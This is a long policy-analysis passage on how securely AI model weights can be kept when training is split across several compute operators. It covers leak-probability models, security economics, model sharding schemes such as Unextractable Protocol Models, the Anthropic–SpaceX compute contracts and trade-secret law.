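The formula treats a site as a single unit, but adding an operator also enlarges the attack surface (the points where an attacker could get in), and some parts of that surface grow faster than others. For illustration, the table assumes that each operator gives 60 people access to the machines or their management systems and has 30 relevant suppliers, 20 of which serve every operator.

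| Operators | People with access | Links through one hub | Links if every pair connects | Different suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 180 | 3 | 3 | 50 |
| 5 | 300 | 5 | 10 | 70 |
| 10 | 600 | 10 | 45 | 120 |

The number of people involved is the total across all sites, counting contractors who work at several sites only once. The number of suppliers grows more slowly because operators share some of them, but a compromise at a shared supplier could expose several operators at once. RAND lists equipment, outside code and vendors with access to information among the routes to stolen weights. A developer would need each operator's supplier list to identify the shared suppliers.

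The number of links between sites depends on the network design. If every site connects only to a central server, as in the experiment by Palanciyan and colleagues, n operators need n links. If every site exchanges data with every other, they need n(n − 1)/2, because each site has n − 1 partners and each link joins two sites. Each of these links needs its own keys and access rules, and gives an intruder at one site a possible route to another. A hub has fewer links and is easier to monitor, but anyone who takes it over can read or alter the data passing between all the sites.

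Each additional operator usually brings more management systems as well as more people. Operators have their own tools for restarting machines, monitoring them and granting access, and the developer can see only part of them. Nanos and colleagues found that on one shared monitoring system, the key behind a customer's dashboard could be used to read the records of every other customer, including banks and a national intelligence agency. The records included project names and live data on how busy the chips were, which could help an attacker choose a target, but they did not contain model weights.

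These counts describe opportunities for an attack. They should not be multiplied by p, because p already includes the people and systems at each site. They can show where a new operator would add the most work for whoever checks it.

### How secrets leak as more people share them

The best-known attempt to calculate how the number of people affects a secret comes from research on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to know how long a large group could hide a hoax. He assumed that everyone involved generally tries to keep the secret, that a single leak is enough to expose it, and that leaks are rare and independent. The model covers both deliberate and accidental leaks from inside but leaves out discovery by outsiders. If N people know the secret and each has a yearly chance q of leaking it, the chance of exposure within t years is:

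1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − q)^N))

The inner part, 1 − (1 − q)^N, is the consortium formula applied to people instead of sites. Grimes uses it as a yearly rate of exposure, and the outer part accumulates that rate over time.

He estimated q from three secrets that became public, assuming that each had at least a 50% chance of being exposed by the time it was.

| Secret | People (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Estimated q per year |
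|---|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Flawed forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

At the lowest estimated leak rate, no more than about 2,500 people could share a secret for five years if the chance of exposure is to stay below 5 percent. For ten years, the limit is 1,257. Grimes concludes that secrets probably last because few people know them, not because those people are unusually discreet.

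Critics have disputed nearly every input. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the sample contains only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't, which would make the estimated leak rate too high. The headcounts bias it downward, because they cover whole institutions and most employees knew nothing. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, for example, the same calculation would give a rate 100 times higher. Grimes accepts both uncertainties but expects the true rate to be above his estimate. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, calls the headcounts guesswork and points out that all three cases come from large American institutions.

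Hagen reports another objection, from the philosopher M Dentith, that the people who exposed these secrets were not conspirators, since each discovered what others were doing and reported it. Hagen replies that they did at least work inside or for the institutions concerned. This is a useful correction for a consortium, because anyone close enough to find a way to the weights is a risk, including people who are not supposed to handle them.

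The model's equation was also wrong for groups that change in size, as a reader, nmrqip, pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016). It implied that a secret could become less likely to have leaked as time passed. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed this by adding up the risk from each moment, and the results for groups of constant size did not change. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) later applied the corrected equation to growing groups. A consortium that admits operators one at a time would need the corrected equation.

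For the 300 people in the earlier illustration, the lowest value of q gives a 0.12 percent chance of a leak within a year, and the highest gives 6.8 percent. That range is too wide to decide whether a consortium is safe enough. The criticism does not change the conclusion that risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of people with access, if each person's chance of leaking stays the same.

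Weights also differ from the secrets in Grimes's sample. A person who knows about a surveillance programme can describe it years after leaving, but nobody can memorise trillions of numbers. A technician who loses access without having copied the weights is no longer a risk to them. The model's architecture, however, can leave "in the mind of an engineer", as RAND observes. The people who exposed Grimes's three cases objected to what their institutions were doing, whereas a technician might copy a model for money or under threat.

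### Who pays for security and who bears the loss

The analysis so far treats each operator's risk as fixed, but it depends partly on how much the operator spends on protection. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) studies goods that a group provides jointly. Under its weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. For example, a sea wall protects the people behind it only up to the height of its lowest point.

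Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied this rule to computer security. In his model, each party i gains a value vᵢ if the system holds and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. The chance P that the system holds depends on the lowest effort anyone makes, so party i chooses its effort xᵢ to maximise:

vᵢ × P(lowest effort) − cᵢxᵢ

No member gains by doing more than the least careful one, because the extra effort would cost money without improving safety. Each member therefore matches the others until further effort would cost more than the added safety is worth to it. The member with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the level of effort for everyone.

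In Varian's model, adding operators lowers reliability only if the operators differ. If they are identical, the level of security they choose is also the best one for the group, however many there are. If their costs vary, a larger group is more likely to include an operator for whom security is very expensive, and reliability falls.

A consortium fits the rule only approximately, since a careful operator still reduces the total risk a little even when another is careless. The larger problem is that the developer loses the most from a theft, while the operators do much of the protecting. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and the operator a contract worth $20 million. Lowering the yearly risk by one percentage point is then worth $10 million a year to the developer but only $200,000 to the operator. Left to itself, the operator would reject a $1 million measure that did this,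 even though the two companies together would gain about $9 million.

Deterrence is also weaker when an operator, rather than the developer, defends the model. In Varian's model of a contest between a defender and an attacker, the outcome depends on each side's cost of effort relative to what it stands to gain. The attacker gives up if the defender's ratio is lower, but if the attacker's is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort and the attacks continue. A stolen model is worth the same to a thief whichever site it comes from, but the model is worth much less to an operator than to the developer. Placing a replica with an operator can therefore make an attack worthwhile when attacking the developer would not be.

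Some evidence suggests that people free ride less under the weakest-link rule than feared. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had participants contribute in sequence and compared several rules. As they expected, free riding was lowest under the weakest-link rule, where a participant who holds back lowers the result for everyone, including themselves. This incentive to contribute is much weaker for an operator that bears little of the loss.

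Varian's results suggest two ways to increase operators' effort on security. When parties act in turn and can see what the others have done, they settle on the highest level of effort that the least motivated one will accept. Openness about each operator's security can therefore keep operators from doing little just because the others do little, but it can't raise effort above that level. Raising it further requires changing what the operators stand to lose. For weakest-link systems, Varian finds that making parties pay for any failure, whoever caused it, does not generally produce the right level of effort. A better rule sets a required standard of care and makes those who fell below it pay. That rule only works if someone can establish what each operator did, and after a theft of weights it may not be clear which site they came from.

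### Whether more guards make a site safer

Adding guards, inspectors and administrators as a consortium grows could make it less secure. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned of this at nuclear facilities, which were under pressure to hire more guards after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He identified three ways this could happen: one of the extra people might be working for the attackers, each person might do less in the belief that others will act, and managers who feel safer might take greater risks.

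Sagan compared the problem of the dishonest guard to adding engines to an aircraft. More engines make it less likely that all of them stop, but more likely that one catches fire and destroys the plane. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database that attributes 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities to guards. The figure is not adjusted for the number of guards or their level of access, so it does not show that guards steal more often than other staff.

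Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the argument in a computer simulation. Security improved at first as the facility hired more guards, then declined before reaching the desired level. Infiltrators caused the decline, and shirking made it worse. Overconfidence left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators but did not cause a decline. The result depends on the model's assumption that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. A developer that doubled the number of operators but kept the same small inspection team would be in a similar position.

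Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends on how much each added guard reduces the others' effectiveness. In Sagan's example of shirking, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so protection falls to zero with six guards. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.95, protection rises to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any guard force of realistic size. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and Bunn knew of no public data that could show which was right.

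He also pointed out that a larger group can control its own members. A site with very few guards may be unable to require two people to be present for every critical task, but a site with more guards can do this routinely, so a dishonest guard needs an accomplice. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work in threes. But Bunn agreed that rushed hiring is dangerous because it can mean weaker background checks and less training. The AI industry has the same problem with haste. When Nanos and colleagues found a security key missing from one cluster's internal network, the provider blamed the rush to get the machines ready.

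Unlike an extra guard, who protects the same material, an extra operator brings another copy that needs protection. The operator improves security only if its people also watch the other sites. A consortium could arrange this by having a technician from one company work alongside an observer from another. This would be stronger than pairing two employees of the same operator, because their employer could tell both of them to ignore a violation. Rival companies have a reason to report each other's failures, but also to use the visits to spy.

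Observers also need access, so if each of five operators sent two observers to each of the other four, 40 more people would be inside the consortium's sites. Mutual observation would also have to reduce risk substantially to offset the extra copies of the model. Suppose insiders account for half of each site's 2 percent annual risk of theft, and observation prevents all insider thefts. Five operators would still have a 4.9 percent chance of a theft each year, more than double the risk of a single operator without observers.

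### Data needed to estimate the risk

The most direct estimate of p would divide the number of thefts by the number of site-years during which operators held secret weights, but neither figure is public. RAND counts one or two leaks among leading models but does not report how many sites held such models or for how long.

A developer would need about 150 site-years without a theft to be 95 percent confident that the yearly risk at each site is below 2 percent, and a consortium of five operators with one site each would take 30 years to accumulate them. Showing that the risk is below 0.4 percent, the level at which the five operators' combined risk equals that of a single operator at 2 percent, would take about 740 site-years. Pooling records across the industry would help, but old data become less informative as models become more tempting targets and attackers acquire better tools.

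The records would also miss some thefts. RAND reports that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone finds them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they know of never become public. If operators noticed only one theft in four, a true risk of 2 percent would look like 0.5 percent.

A developer could instead estimate how often serious attempts occur and how often they succeed. RAND's experts scored the feasibility of 38 attack methods, but on a scale of 1 to 5 that does not convert into yearly probabilities. For most methods, they were also picturing an average technology company with only basic security. Realistic tests at each operator would give better evidence on success rates, though not on how often real attackers try. Bunn describes mock attacks at American nuclear sites that use equipment similar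 to laser tag. He found them valuable for exposing weaknesses, although the guards know they are being tested.

Estimating the common-cause share needs more detail. Operators would have to report near misses as well as breaches, along with the software versions, suppliers and contractors involved, to show when the same weakness had appeared at several sites. They would also need to record how many people had access at the time. Without that number, nobody can tell whether a site had few incidents because its staff were trustworthy or because fewer people had access.

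## Splitting a model so that no operator holds all of it

If every site has a replica of the model, a thief has to breach only one operator. A developer could instead give each operator a shard, meaning some of the model's layers, so that a thief would need to steal a shard from every site. Large training runs already split models across machines inside a data center, because a frontier model is too big for one chip. Splitting a model between companies is harder because the parts have to exchange data constantly.

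### Why slow links favour full copies

A language model is a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. In pipeline parallelism, the developer cuts the stack into blocks of consecutive layers, called stages, and each site holds one. The first stage processes a batch of text and sends its results, called activations, to the second, and so on. The last stage compares the model's predictions with the real text. Corrections, called gradients, then pass back through the sites in reverse order, and each site uses them to adjust its own layers.

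A pipeline stage cannot process a batch until its neighbour's data arrive, whereas a site with a replica can take hundreds of steps before exchanging data with other sites. Kryś and colleagues give the example of a training step that takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet that takes 60. Sites that exchange after every step spend 6.25 percent of their time computing, while sites that exchange every 500 steps spend over 97 percent. When they wrote in 2025, it was still an open question whether pipeline parallelism could save a similar amount of time.

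| | Data parallelism | Pipeline parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| Each site holds | The whole model | One block of layers |
| Sites exchange | Changes to the weights | Activations and gradients |
| Frequency | Every few hundred steps is enough | Every batch, in both directions |
| Average rate each way (illustration) | 7 Gbit/s | 670 Gbit/s |
| If one site drops out | The others continue | The run stops, unless another site holds the same layers |
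| A thief at one site gets | The whole model | One shard |

The rates assume the trillion-weight model from the earlier illustration. With data parallelism, its sites exchange 2 TB updates every 38 minutes. With pipeline parallelism, each stage sends the next 16,384 numbers per token at 2 bytes each. Covering 20 trillion tokens in 90 days therefore requires a link of about 84 GB per second. That link could copy out one site's 400 GB shard in about five seconds, so limits on outgoing data would protect a shard even less than they protect a replica.

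Training with replicas works well over long distances. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a 12-billion-weight model that trained about as fast on scattered hardware as on hardware in one place. Ordinary data parallelism, which synchronises at every step, was more than ten times slower on the scattered hardware.

Pipeline parallelism over slow links requires much smaller messages, but activations are harder to compress than updates. Errors in compressed updates can partly cancel out when the developer averages the updates, according to *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026). An error in an activation affects everything that later layers calculate from it.

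Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) nevertheless reported in *Subspace Networks* that they had compressed activations by up to 99 percent without harming training, over connections as slow as 80 Mbit/s. Their method restricts what most layers can output, so a site can send a short summary from which the next site reconstructs the full activations. Avraham and colleagues, also at Pluralis Research, used a version of it to train their 8.6-billion-weight model in seven stages. The network processed 63 percent as much text as a conventional cluster with the same computing power would have. The model's prediction error stayed close to that of a centralised reference run, but the reference used the same compression, so the comparison doesn't measure how compression affected the error.

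*ResBM* (Aboudib, Brady and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the competing company Macrocosmos, measured how much compression harms models of 2 billion and 3.5 billion weights split into eight or more stages. With the Pluralis method, perplexity ended 49 to 57 percent higher than without compression, and the gap was still growing. With Macrocosmos's own method, it ended 27 to 35 percent higher, and the gap was roughly stable. Macrocosmos ran each configuration only once, but the results are a good reason to doubt that extreme compression is harmless. Milder compression does less harm, and the method in *Learned Subspace Compression* raised perplexity by about 8 percent when it made activations 16 times smaller.

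Five large operators might not need extreme compression. Kryś and colleagues mention unused fibre-optic cable across the United States as a way to link distant sites. Larger models also need less bandwidth for each unit of computation. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation. Most methods that tolerate slow links still put a full copy of the model at every site. A consortium that wants to avoid this would have to pay for fast links or accept a worse model.

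The consortium would also have to accept more interruptions. If each of five sites is available 99 percent of the time and they fail independently, all five are available together only about 95 percent of the time. Giving each shard to two operators would reduce these interruptions. In *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs*, Obeidi, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined compressed pipelines with replicas that synchronise rarely, and found that the compression made the results only modestly worse in models of up to 1 billion weights.

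### Unextractable Protocol Models

The most developed scheme for keeping a split model secret comes from open networks. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes that participants train a model together and own shares of it in proportion to the computing power they contribute. Customers could use the model only through the network, and their fees would repay the participants. A participant who copied the whole model could undercut the network, so Long requires that extracting a usable copy take more computing power than training one from scratch.

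Splitting the model does not achieve this by itself, because a participant can leave, rejoin under a new name and receive a different stage. Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2025), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, call this a piecewise Sybil attack. Suppose an attacker controls a fraction f of the machines, and the network keeps R copies of each of S stages and assigns machines to them at random. The chance that the attacker has held every stage after t rounds is:

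(1 − (1 − f)^(Rt))^S

For example, if a model is split into ten stages with ten copies of each, an attacker who controls one machine in a thousand would almost certainly have all ten stages after 1,000 rounds.

The defence is to keep changing the shards so that pieces from different rounds do not fit together. In a simplified example with single numbers in place of weights, stage A multiplies its input by 6 and stage B multiplies the result by 2, for a total of 12. Round one multiplies A's number by 5 and divides B's by 5, giving 30 and 0.4. Round two does the same with a further factor of 3, giving 90 and 0.133. Each pair still multiplies to 12, but A's number from round one and B's from round two multiply to 4.

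The real scheme does this with large matrices, which are grids of numbers:

1. One stage generates a random matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹, which cancels it, and sends them to the next stage.
2. The first stage multiplies its final weights V by T. The next stage multiplies its first weights U by T⁻¹.
3. Both stages delete T and T⁻¹. The model behaves as before, because VT × T⁻¹U = VU.
4. At the next round they repeat this with a new matrix, on top of all the earlier ones.

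To connect V from round 3 to U from round 7, a thief would need the product of the matrices from rounds 4 to 7. Someone who joined the second stage in round 7 knows only that round's matrix. New participants must also wait two rounds before starting, so nobody can switch stages between consecutive rounds.

The design of modern language models also makes them harder to steal. Each layer adds its result to its input through a skip connection, which ties the changes at one edge of a stage to those at the other. A thief therefore needs every stage from within three consecutive rounds. The chance of getting them is about (t − 2)(3fR)^S, which for the attacker in the illustration is less than one in a billion even after a million rounds.

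Long and colleagues tested the scheme on small models:

| Question | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model still work? | Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion weights), Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Perplexity changed by less than 0.01 after 10,000 rounds at 32-bit precision |
| What does it cost in use? | Llama 3.2 (1 billion), a round every 30 seconds | 3% more time, 0.1% more traffic, 10% more accelerator memory |
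| Does training still work? | Three sizes of GPT-2, the smallest with 124 million weights | Final error within 0.01 of normal training, for 1.6% more time |
| Can a thief repair mismatched shards? | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Repair took at least 60% of the training needed from scratch |

At the lower precisions commonly used in practice, rounding errors eventually ruined the model unless each stage also kept a high-precision copy of its weights. The scheme works with optimizers that keep a simple running average of past gradients, such as Muon, but not with the widely used AdamW, which also averages their squares. Avraham and colleagues used AdamW, so they would have had to change optimizers to adopt the scheme. All the tests simulated the network on a single machine.

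The 60 percent repair cost falls short of the standard that Long set in 2024, although it rose to about 80 percent when the thief wanted a better model. Long and colleagues argue that even 10 percent of a large model's training cost is beyond most attackers. But they measured the repair of a model with a mismatch at every layer, and a model split among five operators would have only four mismatched boundaries. They also found that the gentler settings used to adjust a finished model worked best for repairing models with few mismatches, which suggests those models had less to relearn. A thief who stole all five shards would therefore probably need much less than 60 percent to repair the model.

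### Five large operators instead of thousands of small ones

The scheme assumes that no attacker or coalition controls more than a tiny share of the machines, and that most participants are honest. In a consortium of five equal operators, each supplies 20 percent of the hardware and any three form a majority.

The scheme was designed to stop an operator from rejoining under new names to collect more shards. Admission by agreement already prevents this, because the developer has signed a contract with each operator and inspected its buildings, and each operator would keep the same shard throughout the run.

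Changing the shards would still help against an outsider who breaches the sites one after another, copying one shard in March and another in June. It does nothing against members who collude, or against an intruder who is inside all five sites at once, because shards copied in the same round can be combined. RAND found that most advanced intruders stay undetected for years, so one might be able to wait until it had access to all five sites.

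A thief with mismatched shards who sees the activations for the same input in two different rounds may also be able to take a shortcut and solve for the missing matrices. Long and colleagues consider this impractical, because inputs rarely repeat and a participant who faked activations would stand out from others running the same stage. That comparison would be impossible in a consortium with only one copy of each stage.

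The computation needed for repair is also a weaker deterrent against large operators. If five equal sites trained a model for 90 days, doing 60 percent of that work alone would take one operator 270 days on the hardware it had supplied. Some likely members have far more hardware than that and already train frontier models. They would still need suitable training data, which an open network can publish but a closed developer keeps secret. A pipeline helps keep the data secret because the operators of the middle stages handle only activations and never need the text.

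### The risk when a thief needs several shards

Let p again be each site's yearly risk of a breach and β the share of that risk that comes from common causes. The chance that a thief gets all n shards within a year is:

βp + (1 − βp)((1 − β)p)^n

The table applies the same reasoning to five sites with p at 2 percent, which is still an assumed value. The first row shows the risk when every site holds a full replica, so one site is enough to expose the whole model.

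| Sites a thief must breach | Independent breaches | One tenth of risk from common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 of 5 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Any 2 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.51% |
| Any 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.21% |
| Any 4 of 5 | 8 in 10 million | 0.20% |
| All 5 | 3 in a billion | 0.20% |

If breaches are independent, each extra shard a thief needs makes theft far less likely. If one cause can breach several sites, the risk stops falling at about 0.2 percent, and needing three shards protects the model almost as well as needing five. A risk of 0.2 percent is still a tenth of the risk with a single operator, so splitting the model is worthwhile if the developer can afford the links between sites. To reduce the risk further, the developer would have to reduce what the sites have in common.

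By the same calculation, a consortium would gain little from changing the shards over time. If breaches are independent, a thief who can collect shards over three years has about a 7 in 10 million chance of getting all five. Changing the shards would lower that chance further but barely reduce the 0.2 percent, because a flaw that opens every site at once lets a thief copy matching shards.

Backup copies, by contrast, reduce secrecy only slightly. With ten operators and two copies of each shard, the risk stays at about 0.2 percent a year, as long as the extra sites don't increase the common-cause risk.

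Splitting makes sabotage harder to detect. Long found that the most efficient known methods for tolerating malicious participants do not extend to sharded training. With one site per stage, the developer has no matching updates to compare, and a saboteur's layers process all of the training text instead of a fifth of it. The developer could still run random spot checks if it recorded what enters and leaves each stage.

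### What an incomplete set is worth

A thief with four of the five shards could keep them fixed and train a replacement for the fifth. Long and colleagues describe this attack but do not measure how much compute it would take. It should take much less than training the whole model from scratch, because the thief has only a fifth of the weights to learn, and skip connections may carry some useful information past a missing middle stage. A developer should therefore plan for a thief who needs only four shards, or perhaps three. Judging by the table, this would barely change the risk once common causes are included.

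A single shard can't function as the full model, but it reveals the width and design of the layers. An operator that builds rival models might value this information more than a stolen copy of the model that it could never use openly.

### Who holds the assembled model

In the run by Avraham and colleagues, Pluralis had access to every part of the model, although they write that in their system "no single party ever possesses the full weights". The company operated every machine in the first and last stages and four in each of the five middle stages, and it saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps.

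A closed developer wants access to the whole model because it has to test it, improve it and sell its services. The developer's own storage then becomes the best target for thieves. If that storage carried the same 2 percent yearly risk as an operator's site, the total risk with five shards would be about 2.2 percent, nearly all of it from the developer's storage.

Work after the initial training is also easier with whole copies of the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. Kryś and colleagues note that the model may run 1,000 times for each update to the weights. Each token of an answer has to pass through every stage of the model before the next can begin. With five sites in a loop and a delay of 20 milliseconds between neighbours, a split model could write at most ten tokens per second in any one answer, even if the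 computing took no time. It could work on many answers at once, but that wouldn't speed up any one of them.

Serving customers has the same problem, so a developer would want the whole model at every site that does either job. That brings back the risk of having replicas. To keep the shards apart, the developer would have to do this work on its own premises and own enough hardware to replace what it had hoped to rent.

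## What contracts can require and enforce

Before an operator receives a replica, the developer can require it by contract to guard the weights and not to copy them. If the operator breaks the contract, the developer can sue for damages or a court order. The contract doesn't physically prevent copying, so it protects the weights only if the operator has enough to lose by breaking it.

### Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX

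In 2026 Anthropic began renting computing capacity from a direct rival, SpaceX. Elon Musk's rocket company had merged with his AI company xAI, which makes the Grok models. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Two weeks later, SpaceX published its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. According to the S-1 passage quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June 2026, for capacity at Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus II. Either company could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

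The companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on October 26, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the terms in the two companies' filings.

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's S-1, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total if the deal runs to the end | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
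| End date | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Notice period | 90 days | 90 days |

The contracts are not public. In May, staff at the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing them. According to Cape Fear Advisors, which quotes the reply, SpaceX said that these were ordinary business contracts, that it did not substantially depend on them, and that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" if Anthropic left. Outsiders know the price, length and exit terms, but not whether SpaceX's technicians can open the servers unsupervised, how soon SpaceX must report a break-in, or what it would owe Anthropic for a stolen model. Anthropic may well have negotiated strict terms on these points.

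After the announcement, Musk also wrote that SpaceX could take its machines back if Anthropic's AI did anything to "harm humanity", a right that neither company's published terms mention. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm and calls this a new supply chain risk. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, notes that the press release did not mention the right and that it may not be in the contract. Musk later said that SpaceX had asked for the short commitment because it might need the capacity back, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. By July he was promising never to cut Anthropic off, according to iMasters' *Elon Musk aluga servidores para a rival Anthropic* (2026). Social media posts are weak evidence of what a contract says, and the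 90-day exit is the only such right that the filings confirm.

How quickly a contract can end affects secrecy as well as business. With 90 days' notice, a developer can move its work and wipe the machines. If the operator took the machines back immediately, the model's weights could still be on them. A consortium agreement should therefore bar operators from taking control of any machine until the developer has wiped it, even during a dispute.

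Reports suggest that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference. The announcement, quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*, promised more capacity for paying Claude subscribers. The site is also awkward for training. It mixes three generations of Nvidia chips, so the faster ones wait for the slower ones at every training step, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, which relies on a report by the investment bank Mirae Asset Securities. xAI reportedly got only 11 percent of the cluster's theoretical computing power. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of delays in the connections to SpaceX's other data centers.

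Verdict reports that Anthropic extended the deal to Colossus II within weeks. SpaceX was training Grok 5 there at the time, and Tom's Hardware describes the site's chips as uniform, which suits training. The passage in SpaceX's S-1 mentions only "access to compute capacity", so Anthropic could use its share for training or inference. Both require putting the model weights on SpaceX's machines, and SpaceX trains its own models, so it would know how to use the weights.

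### Clauses for a consortium

A consortium agreement would need at least eight kinds of clause.

| Clause | What it could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Nobody from the operator logs in to the developer's machines or opens a server without the developer's approval | The operator still controls the building and the management controllers |
| Named staff | Only people on an agreed list enter the rooms with the developer's hardware | Emergencies and night shifts create pressure for exceptions |
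| Subcontractors | Repair firms, cleaners and suppliers accept the same duties in writing | The developer may be unable to sue them under a contract it did not sign |
| Breach notice | The operator reports a suspected intrusion within 24 hours and preserves its records | The operator may not notice, or may have reasons to wait |
| Audit rights | The developer can inspect sites and records, sometimes without warning | The right is worth little if the developer seldom uses it |
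| Deletion | The operator destroys failed drives and certifies that it has kept no copy | A certificate cannot prove that no copy exists |
| Liability | The operator pays for losses that it, its staff or its subcontractors cause | The operator may be unable to pay |
| Expulsion | The developer can suspend a site immediately and remove it from the run | The weights may already have left |

The breach clause should require the operator to report a theft as soon as it suspects one. This brings false alarms, but it lets the developer cut off the site while an intruder is still copying. If the duty begins only once the operator has confirmed a theft, its lawyers can spend weeks deciding whether anything is certain. The clause should also require the operator to share its records, since neither the operator nor the developer may be able to trace an intrusion alone, as OpenAI and Hugging Face found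 in July 2026.

The developer can itself enforce part of the deletion clause. If it alone holds the keys to the stored checkpoints, destroying a key makes every copy encrypted with that key useless, including copies that the operator forgot or hid. This doesn't help with a copy that someone took from a machine's memory.

Expulsion is an unusually credible threat in a consortium that uses replicas, because the other sites can carry on training. A developer that depends on one provider for much of its capacity can't threaten to leave as credibly. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that either company could end the SpaceX agreements before replacement capacity arrives. If that happened, Anthropic would be short of machines, which gives it a reason to tolerate breaches it might otherwise punish.

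A developer has the most bargaining power before a site receives any weights, and can use it to set conditions on payment. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Google's payments to SpaceX depended on SpaceX delivering 110,000 chips by September 30, 2026, and until then Google could end the contract or take fewer chips. A consortium could set a similar condition for security, so that an operator earns nothing until its site passes an agreed test.

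### What trade-secret law adds

A contract binds only the companies that sign it. Trade-secret law also covers outsiders who acquire or use a secret when they know, or should know, that someone obtained it improperly. Under the main US statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner must show that the information is valuable because it is secret and that they took "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Closed weights should easily meet the first condition.

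The second depends on the developer's own conduct. A developer can normally share a secret with contractors without losing protection if they have agreed to keep it confidential, so the access limits and staff lists in a consortium agreement also serve as evidence in a later lawsuit. The measures needn't be perfect, but a developer that writes strict rules and ignores violations weakens its case. Nanos and colleagues tested one cluster where the provider kept a key to every host. If a developer knowingly sent its weights to such a cluster, a thief's lawyers would argue that it had failed to protect them.

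The statute also permits reverse engineering, which means working out a secret by studying a lawfully obtained product. An operator lawfully possesses its own machines and might argue that it only observed how they behaved. The contract should therefore forbid the operator from analysing the weights, the architecture or the traffic between chips.

If the developer wins, it can recover its losses and any further profit the thief made. For wilful and malicious theft, the court can add up to twice that amount. The court can also issue an injunction, which is powerful against a known company within its reach because it can order the company to stop using the model, surrender its copies and submit to inspection. Disobeying can bring fines or jail.

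An injunction is far weaker once the weights are public. In 1999 a program for decrypting DVDs appeared on the internet, and the industry's licensing body won an injunction in California against people who had posted it. An appeals court reversed the injunction in 2004 because the program had spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret by the time the judge granted it. Leaked weights could spread as quickly, although respectable companies might avoid the model for fear of a lawsuit.

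### When a penalty deters theft

A purely calculating operator will leave the weights alone only if theft would cost it more than it would gain. As a test:

probability of detection × collectible damages > gain from theft

Detection here has to include proof of the breach, because an operator pays no damages on suspicion alone. Collectible damages are the amount the developer can recover, which may be less than the court awards.

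Suppose the probability of detection is 30 percent and the operator has $200 million of assets that the developer could collect. The expected penalty is $60 million, so any theft worth more than that is profitable. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than $60 million to train, and newer models cost far more. If a stolen model were worth $1 billion to the operator, the developer would have to be able to collect about $3.3 billion to deter the theft at the same odds. If it could collect only $200 million, even certain detection would not be enough.

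The assumed 30 percent may be too high. It would require, for example, a 75 percent chance that the developer notices the theft, a 50 percent chance that it then traces the theft to the right operator, and an 80 percent chance that it then proves the theft in court. Halving any one of these chances halves the expected penalty.

Contract law limits how far the parties can raise the penalty for a breach to make up for low odds of catching it. American and English courts will enforce an agreed sum if it bears a reasonable relation to the harm or to the interest it protects, but not if it merely punishes. Trade-secret law allows larger awards. A court can take away the thief's entire gain and add up to twice that amount, so the thief can lose three times what the theft earned. Even the maximum award deters theft only if the odds of being caught exceed one in three, which is slightly higher than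 the 30 percent in the illustration.

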